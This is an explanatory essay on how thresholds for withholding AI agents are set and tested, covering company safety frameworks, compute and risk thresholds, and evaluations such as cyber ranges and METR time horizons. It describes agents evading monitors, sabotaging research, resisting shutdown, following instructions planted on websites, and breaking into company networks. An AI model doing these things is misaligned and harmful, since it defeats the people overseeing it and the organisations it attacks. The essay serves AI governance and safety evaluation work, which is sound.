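Researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety. The guidance that followed includes a principle called validated deployment, under which an agent's release criteria should depend on its autonomy, the sensitivity of its domain and the range of capabilities it can use. An agent that drafts replies for a furniture shop might need only light testing, while the same agent with authority to change hospital records would need far more. The organisation using the agent decides how much autonomy to grant and when to extend or restrict it. Independent testers check the agent in realistic conditions, and assessment continues after release. The principle does not name a level at which developers must withhold an agent, so a threshold rule would have to add one.

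*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, developed at Singapore's government technology agency. In the framework, a "capability" is a kind of action that a system can take on its own with the tools it has. Capabilities fall into three groups: cognitive, such as planning and delegating; interaction, such as searching the internet or making payments; and operational, such as running code or changing files. The framework traces each risk to one of these capabilities, to a component of the agent or to the design of the wider system, and then pairs the risk with technical controls. Internet access, for example, brings the risk that a malicious website will slip instructions to the agent.

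Khoo and colleagues chose to classify actions instead of tools because many search tools do the same job, while one connection to a code-hosting site allows many different actions. Rules for individual tools would also go out of date quickly. But the framework is too coarse to set a threshold on its own. Under it, a poor programmer and a brilliant one have the same capability if both can run code, so developers still need tests of skill.

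### Five hard cases

A rule could withhold systems that exceed a threshold for autonomy, systems that exceed a threshold for capability, or only systems that exceed both. The choice matters most for systems that are high on one and low on the other.

A heating controller that adjusts a boiler all winter without asking anyone has full autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe a similarly autonomous agent, which runs unsupervised in the background with a calculator as its only tool. An autonomy threshold would needlessly restrict both systems, whereas a capability threshold would allow them, as would a rule that restricts only systems exceeding both thresholds. A simple controller can still kill people if it runs a chemical plant, but the plant's own safety rules should cover that risk.

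A very capable model with no tools can only answer questions, and a person carries out every action. An autonomy threshold would therefore exclude the model, as would a rule that requires both high capability and high autonomy, so only a capability threshold would cover it. The model may still be able to explain how to make a weapon, and someone who stole it could add tools. To find out whether it could break into a network, the developer would also have to test it with tools that the product lacks.

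If the developer releases this model as a chat assistant, a customer could connect it to a web browser, an email account and software that runs code. Any autonomy threshold the developer applied at release would not have covered the resulting agent. An autonomy certificate would lapse at this point, but somebody has to notice the change, and it may go unnoticed if the customer is running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. A capability threshold can catch the model before release if the developer tests it with the tools that customers are likely to add. A rule that requires both thresholds works only if it counts the autonomy that customers could give the model.

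A thousand agents of limited capability may succeed where one would fail. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of finding a way into a network, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The real figure would be lower because copies of one model tend to fail for the same reasons, and extra copies may add nothing if the task is entirely beyond the model. But agents can also share discoveries, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face, although those agents were highly capable.

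A capability threshold covers a group of agents working together only if the developer tests the group as a whole. An autonomy threshold can cover the group if the agents work without people, but this depends on how it defines autonomy. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI, so a thousand agents that constantly consulted one another could score low on autonomy with no person involved. A rule that requires both thresholds to be met therefore needs whole-group testing and a definition of autonomy that counts only people as users.

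The last case is an agent whose human approver accepts everything. The agent is formally at level 4 but operates at level 5 in practice, so an autonomy threshold set at level 5 doesn't cover it. Neither does a rule that requires both level 5 autonomy and high capability. A capability threshold covers it whatever the approver does. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about developers' thresholds for earning money autonomously, arguing that an agent that needs one simple approval to do so is about as risky as an agent that needs none.

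Many users may approve an agent's requests without checking them closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, and users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

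Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because it was making the automated check its default. The testers also were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Even so, a rule should not treat an agent as less autonomous just because a person clicks "approve", unless someone has tested how often that person catches planted errors.

### What the wording must specify

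Capability is the better trigger for withholding a system, because a customer can change an agent's autonomy after release with a single setting. Limits on autonomy are more useful as conditions of release. For example, a developer could require customers to have a person approve certain actions. But an agent's capability also depends on how people set it up, so a capability threshold has to describe the set-up as well as the model.

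The invented company with the network-probing agent could write its rule to cover the model and any retrained version, with any tools a customer could connect for less than $100,000, running in up to 500 copies that can exchange messages and are allowed to run code and use the internet without a person's approval. It would then test that set-up, even if it planned to sell something weaker. If the rule left out the number of copies, the company could test one agent and sell 500, and if it left out permissions, the company could test an agent that waits for approval and sell one that does not.

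The company would also have to repeat the test before it let a customer run 5,000 copies or gave the agent a new permission. It can enforce limits on copies and permissions while the model runs on the company's own computers. Customers who download an open-weight model choose the tools, permissions and number of copies themselves, so its developer would have to test the most powerful set-up they could afford to build.

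## Which capability levels should count

The hypothetical company with the network-probing agent set its threshold at the ability to take control of a mid-sized firm's network without human help. It could have chosen an easier task, such as finding one known flaw, or a far harder one, such as shutting down a country's hospitals. If the threshold is too low, the company withholds a useful agent for no good reason, but if it is too high, the harm may come before the rule takes effect. Developers therefore try to derive their thresholds from the harms they want to prevent.

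### Working back from a harm

To derive a threshold, a developer starts with a harm severe enough to justify withholding a system. The developer lists the steps that lead to the harm, decides who might attempt them, and looks for the step where those people now fail because they lack the skill. The threshold is the level at which an AI system could do that step for them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which the company analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each threshold as the smallest set of capabilities a model needs to follow one of them.

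Suppose a criminal gang with money but no elite hackers wants to shut down a large hospital group's computers for weeks. It has to choose a target (say, a 90% chance of success), get through the target's defences (1%), spread through the network unnoticed (40%) and keep the systems down while staff try to restore them (50%). It needs all four steps to succeed, so its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.0018, or about one attempt in 550.

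An AI system that chose targets perfectly would raise the overall chance only to 0.002. A system that got through the defences half the time would raise it to 0.09, or one attempt in eleven, which is 50 times as high as before. The gang lacks the skill to get through the defences, so the threshold should be based on an AI system's ability to do that.

The threshold depends on which attacker is assumed. A state intelligence agency already employs people who can break into hospitals, so the same system would add little to its chances. Sometimes the obstacle is materials rather than skill. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets no threshold for nuclear weapons and lists them only as a subject for further research, partly because building one takes fissile material and specialised equipment.

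Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases one threshold on a scenario in which attackers try to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The attackers have millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from top programmes, but they lack one of the few hundred world-leading specialists who could design such a weapon. A model crosses the threshold if it can take that specialist's place.

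Anthropic compares the team's chances with its chances using only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, a developer could compare each model only with the one before it and miss that a series of small improvements had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's baseline for biological and chemical weapons is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's for misuse is a world without generative AI.

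OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible path to the harm, and tests that track it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new compared with what people could do in 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria keep the list short, but even a serious danger gets no threshold if nobody can test for it yet. OpenAI lists an agent's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown only as a subject for research, because it thinks the path to harm is too poorly understood.

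The derivation also has to change when the danger is the agent itself, because there is no human attacker who lacks a skill. The harm is instead prevented because the agent cannot hide what it is doing or cannot reach anything important, and a threshold has to describe the point at which that stops being true.

### What the companies have written

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies of this kind. The thresholds most relevant to agents at the three best-known developers are as follows.

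| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on computer networks | Two levels, High and Critical | No threshold | One critical level |
| Automated AI research | Two levels, High and Critical | One threshold with two alternative tests | Two critical levels, for acceleration and automation |
| Agents that act against people's wishes | Exploratory tiers in a separate document written for regulators | A threshold for systems in high-stakes settings | A lower, "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness |

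OpenAI defines High capabilities as those that make existing dangers significantly worse, and Critical capabilities as those that create a kind of danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the work of finding and exploiting flaws useful to attackers. It is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

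Google DeepMind has one critical capability level for cyber attacks. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Two testers could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it has reached this level, because they also have to predict how much harm would follow.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber attacks. The policy covers only the catastrophic risks Anthropic gives the highest priority, and Anthropic deals with others elsewhere, for example in its rules for users. An agent could still reach OpenAI's most dangerous cybersecurity level without crossing any threshold Anthropic has set for that risk.

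All three companies have thresholds for automated AI research, because a system that speeds up AI development could bring every other danger sooner. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The forum commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers this level low enough because models below it are not frightening in this respect. The Critical level is fully automated research. OpenAI would consider it reached if an agent were better than human research scientists, or if a leap between model generations, such as from o1 to o3, took a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and progress continued at that pace for several months.

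Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies when people have used a model to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Its automation level applies to a model that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. The acceleration level describes a speedup that has already happened, so the company can confirm it only after the danger has begun. OpenAI's measure of the time between model generations has the same weakness, so OpenAI calls it a "lagging" indicator and pairs it with the description of a superhuman scientist.

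### Anthropic's two tests for automated research

Anthropic's threshold covers any field in which very fast research could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now, the company tests only for AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it passes either of two tests.

The replacement test is met if Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The acceleration test requires that AI capabilities in general are improving at double the normal rate, or soon will be. Anthropic compares the rate with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest progress it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to still faster progress.

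Doubling the pace of AI progress is more demanding than it sounds because progress compounds. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a 9-fold scale-up. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which requires an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one. If computing power still only tripled that year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

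Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for AI research. An earlier policy set the threshold at automating the work of entry-level AI researchers. In early February 2026, Anthropic reported that ruling this out for new models increasingly required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Later that month it replaced the policy, and the new threshold was compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, for example if experiments still have to wait for computers.

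A further revision in July specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI only prevents a slowdown. Suppose easy ideas are running out and progress would have fallen to half its usual pace, but agents bring it back to normal. This would not count, even though progress is twice as fast as it would be without them. Anthropic reasons that progress may well continue at the same rate if the two effects keep cancelling out. But in that case the company would already depend heavily on agents for its research, and if the slowdown ended, progress could accelerate suddenly with no change in the models. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

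### Thresholds for agents that act on their own

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, meaning systems whose behaviour departs from what people intend, depends only partly on capability. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. A system crosses the threshold if these together make it plausible that it could commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the chance of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks that in the near term such sabotage is most likely inside AI companies, where an agent could influence how developers train its successors or tamper with evidence about its own safety.

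Google DeepMind sets a "tracked" capability level below its critical ones to catch significant but less than severe harm. It concerns stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) and situational awareness (the ability to discover and use facts about where the model is running). A model reaches this level when the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards.

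OpenAI's main framework has no threshold of this kind, but the document the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law has tiers for loss of control. These tiers are still exploratory, except those for self-improvement. At the second tier, a model completes long, complex tasks about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably determine whether it is evading control.

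### Systems that cross one line and not another

All three companies have thresholds for biological or chemical weapons and for automated AI research, and all treat work done without human help as a sign of greater danger. But the same agent could have a different status at each company.

Agents that tripled the pace of AI progress for a year would cross Anthropic's threshold, which requires a doubling, and almost certainly Google DeepMind's acceleration level. They would not meet OpenAI's time criterion, which requires the time between generations to fall to a fifth of what it was in 2024, or four weeks in OpenAI's example. Tripling the pace would cut it only to a third, or nearly seven weeks in the same example. The agents would therefore reach OpenAI's Critical level only if one of them was also a superhuman research scientist.

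A model that could replace a company's entire research staff and do equally good work, but at four times the cost, would meet Anthropic's threshold. It would not meet Google DeepMind's automation level, which requires roughly comparable costs, or OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a superhuman agent. The difference in cost matters less than it seems, since a rich company might gladly pay four times as much for researchers it could copy without limit.

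An agent that is very good at hiding its actions but stays in a sealed laboratory would probably reach Google DeepMind's stealth level. It would not cross Anthropic's misalignment threshold, because nobody relies on it and it can't access anything important. If the company then used the agent for its own programming, the agent would cross Anthropic's threshold without any change to the model. Anthropic's threshold has the advantage of following the danger closely. But a company comes to rely on an agent through many small decisions, and no single test can show when it relies on the agent too much.

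Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory. The threshold covers models that could systematically change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risks did not fit its criteria, and now handles them through usage rules and investigations.

These differences would matter less if every company set thresholds for all the dangers that any of them takes seriously. The strongest case is for Anthropic to add a cybersecurity threshold. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can break into a real company, and the danger fits the method for deriving thresholds well, since a shortage of skilled people now limits many attackers.

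### Training compute as an alternative

Lawmakers have mostly set thresholds by counting the calculations used to train a model instead of describing its capabilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under both laws, the threshold determines which developers have extra duties, not which systems must be withheld.

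Compute is easy to estimate. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in its training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) argue for measuring training compute because it correlates with capability and risk, developers know the figure before training ends, and outsiders can verify it. But they recommend it only as a first filter to identify models for closer examination, and think compute alone should not determine which safeguards a model needs.

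Sara Hooker (2024), who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, replies in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger, older ones. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more computing time to answer, which adds little or nothing to its measured training compute.

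Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms become more efficient. If they become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. At that point, a developer could build an equally capable system without reaching either legal threshold.

Later work has strengthened this objection. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that thresholds for training compute could stop working if developers use most of their additional compute to run models instead of training them. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that more than a hundred models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. They find that the number stays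 much steadier if the threshold moves with the largest training run so far.

Heim and Koessler's modest claim that compute is useful as a filter holds up against most of these objections. The largest developers have usually been the first to build the agents that can do the most damage, so a compute filter helps regulators choose whose models to examine, even if it misses some. But Hooker's objections rule out using compute to decide which models to withhold. That rule would hold back a large, harmless translation model while allowing the release of a small model that is excellent at breaking into networks. OpenAI uses legal compute thresholds only in the document it wrote for regulators.

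In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a limit, but has not set the exact threshold.

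Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10, and better models have lower figures. Because perplexity measures the result of training, it captures gains in efficiency that compute misses. Companies could compare their figures only if they all used the same text and none of their models had trained on it. Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements in a model's tools or show whether the model can attack a hospital. Like compute, it would be a better reason to test a model than to withhold it.

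### Risk thresholds as an alternative

A risk threshold sets a limit on risk itself. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024) give the example of a limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. They consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds, because the probability and size of the harm are what people care about. But risk thresholds are harder to evaluate reliably.

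In the hospital example, the gang's overall chance came from multiplying four estimates. If each could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of 16 in either direction, so an estimate of one attempt in 550 could mean anything from about one in 35 to one in 9,000. Someone also has to guess how many gangs will try. A developer that wants to release an agent could choose convenient figures within these ranges without saying anything demonstrably false.

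Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. In the hospital example, suppose ten gangs try each year and society will accept a 5% chance that at least one succeeds. Each attempt can then have at most about a 0.5% chance of success. The three steps other than getting in have a combined chance of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 18%, so a gang's chance of getting in must stay below about 2.8% (0.5 ÷ 18). That chance was 1% without AI, so the capability threshold is an agent that roughly triples a gang's success at getting through a hospital's defences, which testers can look for directly.

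The estimates are as uncertain as before, but now people make them once, in advance, when they have no particular product to defend. Critics can also see which assumption the threshold depends on. If the number of gangs doubles, the company has a clear reason to lower the threshold.

The companies have not published calculations like this, and some of their texts suggest that their thresholds are only loosely tied to particular harms. OpenAI's main framework covers only harms with thousands of victims or comparable economic damage, but the document it wrote for regulators covers harms starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Working back from a much smaller harm should normally produce a lower threshold, yet both documents describe the highest cybersecurity level in almost exactly the same words. Both sizes of harm may require the same capability, but OpenAI has not shown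 that they do.

### Vague wording

Most of these thresholds depend on words that are open to interpretation. OpenAI's Critical level requires attacks on "many" systems that are "hardened", and Google DeepMind requires AI progress to accelerate "substantially". A company that has spent a fortune on a new agent has a strong reason to decide that it falls just short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes expert tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system among the company's grounds for designating a model Critical. OpenAI interpreted "many" cautiously, but a company in a greater hurry could have interpreted it in a way that kept the model below the threshold.

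The companies answer that precise rules go out of date. Anthropic at first fixed its tests in advance, but in 2024 it decided that such tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required. It now calls for a strong argument that a system is safe, without specifying in detail which tests will decide this. Google DeepMind says its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. A very exact threshold also makes it easier for developers to stay just under it, as a company could do by counting only 19 unknown flaws in a month if the threshold were 20.

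Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most exact of those the three companies have published, and it needed two corrections in five months. But readers could find the problems only because the wording was exact. They could not find a similar error in "substantially accelerating", because almost any reading fits it.

Vagueness does much less harm if doubt counts against release. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, and it tightened its monitoring of the model more than three weeks before it reached a firm conclusion. Google DeepMind built the same principle into its stealth level. This default gives a company that wants to release an agent a reason to resolve the doubt, when it would otherwise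 benefit from leaving the matter unclear.

Rewriting a threshold just as models reach it is harder to defend. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it in August, with models approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needs a broader approach than the current framework. That may well be right, but outsiders can't easily tell an improvement from a retreat if a company changes a threshold while it has a model waiting. A company could address this doubt by judging any model already in training under both the old and new wording and applying the stricter result.

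A good threshold can therefore leave the choice of tests open, but it should state the harm, the attacker, the baseline and the amount of help that counts. The invented company's term "mid-sized firm" is too vague. The company could instead specify a gang of ten people with $1 million and no specialist hackers. It would then withhold the agent if testers could not rule out that the agent would triple the gang's chance of breaking into a hospital network, compared with the tools available in 2023. Testers would still have to judge whether their mock hospitals were realistic enough.

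The remaining problem is who should make these judgements. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google DeepMind for continuing to rely on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic accepts the general point, since developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough.

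## How to tell whether a system has crossed a threshold

The invented company now withholds its agent if testers cannot rule out that it would triple a gang's chance of breaking into a hospital network. The testers cannot attack real hospitals, so they have to infer what the agent could do there from evidence they can gather safely. They can set it automated tasks, estimate how long a task it can complete, give it a simulated network to attack, measure how much it helps people, or ask experienced staff what they think it can do. A pass or a fail proves something different with each method.

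### Automated tasks

An automated task is a problem whose solution can be checked by software, such as repairing a faulty program. Testers can run hundreds in a night and repeat them for every new model. In cybersecurity, many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, no model could complete expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

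An agent that passes a test task without cheating has the skill the task requires. But an attack on a real company takes dozens of steps across several computers, and an agent that can do each step separately may still fail to connect them. Failure on an easy task is reassuring if the testers tried hard to help the agent succeed. Once every new model passes the easy tasks, though, those tasks no longer help separate safe models from dangerous ones.

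Harder tasks bring a different problem, because people are poor judges of what will be difficult for an AI system. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models on real software and hardware, OpenAI's model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, but 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. A developer that set its threshold at the elite level would have to be sure that these challenges were harder for the model, and not just for people.

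### METR's time horizon

METR puts tasks on a common scale by measuring how long they take skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

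If t is the time a task takes a human and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the agent's predicted chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical agent might have a 50% time horizon of two hours and a b of 1. Its chance on a four-hour task is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 33%, and its chance on a half-hour task is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 80%. Its 80% time horizon is therefore only 30 minutes.

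The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run unsupervised. An agent's results can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore cannot show whether an agent can do a particular two-hour task, such as getting past a hospital's defences.

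In 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the pace has since increased. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. But Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly everything in the test. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

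METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that capabilities were still growing exponentially on tasks that software can check, but that models were weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

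Statisticians have questioned the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, so raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The forum author ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anything from 5 to 28 hours. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizon is therefore more useful for predicting when models will approach a threshold than for deciding whether a given model has crossed it.

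Critics also doubt that the results carry over to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a projection based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI. The projection put the 80% horizon of the best models of September 2026 at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes. Some of the tasks that OpenAI's staff give their agents may be impossible, which would make its estimate too low. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that none of six models, including the two that led the research group Epoch AI's capability index, did Epoch's work to the standard it expects of employees.

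This criticism applies more strongly to thresholds for automated research than to thresholds for hacking. Research depends on judging which ideas are worth pursuing, and it can take months to find out whether a judgment was right. An agent trying to break into a network usually gets immediate feedback on whether it succeeded, which makes hacking more like METR's tasks.

### Simulated company networks

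To test whether an agent can carry out a whole attack, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are mock networks for practising attacks. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

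AISI had planted a route into that network for the model to find. AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, while Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find its own way through a company network that had no planted route and had passed a security review of its design.

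AISI reported on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two of OpenAI's models solved the range the first time AISI tested them on it. Constantin (2026) gives the detailed figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
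| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

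The system succeeded in all twelve runs. If the runs were independent, testers can be 95% confident that its true success rate on this network is at least 78%. The cost per run also matters when a threshold specifies the attacker's budget. The invented company's rule describes a gang with $1 million, which could pay for nearly 6,000 runs at $168 each.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. This was the right way to test for a capability threshold, because the threshold concerns what the model can do, and safeguards are considered in the release condition. The result is weaker because nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and because a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The extra access makes the range a poorer test of getting in, which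 is the step where the gang in the hospital example mainly fails. The runs are still strong evidence that both models can take over a well-built network once they have a foothold, and AISI said the runs supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical.

The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol show only that one agent with AISI's tools could not solve this range. Agents running the same model took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, where they could share what other agents had discovered. GPT-6 Astra also failed every elite challenge at Irregular, and anyone who saw only that result might have expected it to fail at Zero Energy.

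### Trials of how much a model helps people

For misuse, the question is often how much better people do with the model than without it, a difference researchers call uplift. The best way to measure uplift is to randomly assign people to different tools. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

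A clear difference in such a trial is good evidence that the better tool caused it, at least for that task. A trial that finds no difference is harder to interpret. The model may not help, the trial may have had too few participants, or the participants may not have known how to use the model well.

The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR's pilot compared two recent models, whereas the companies' thresholds use fixed baselines. If three successive models each gave a 1.8-fold speed-up over the one before, the total speed-up over the original baseline would be 5.8-fold.

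These trials can be slow, as in biology. In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk. But the tests mainly covered knowledge, and passing them did not show that the models could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic therefore supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people carry out real laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trial finished.

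A slow trial can still show that models have crossed a threshold, but it can hardly ever show that the newest one has not. If the trial finds that last year's model gave dangerous help, this year's model very probably does too. A finding that last year's model gave no such help is much weaker evidence about this year's.

### Staff judgement

When automated tests can no longer show that a model is below a threshold, developers ask people to judge. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when its threshold for AI research was still the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. According to the system card, the safety document Anthropic publishes with each model release, Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer help rule out this ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them thought three months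 of work on better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher, and the company concluded that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic called this kind of assessment more subjective than it would like.

Staff who work with a model every day notice weaknesses that no test covers, such as losing track of a project's priorities. But the 16 people who said that Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher were a small group, and all of them worked for the company that wanted to release it. Their answer served their employer's interest, so it is weaker evidence than the opposite answer would have been.

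Outside evaluators also have to rely on judgement and on what the developer tells them. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, using the model's strong performance on one research task, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research but was "uncertain". Anthropic could review and edit the text.

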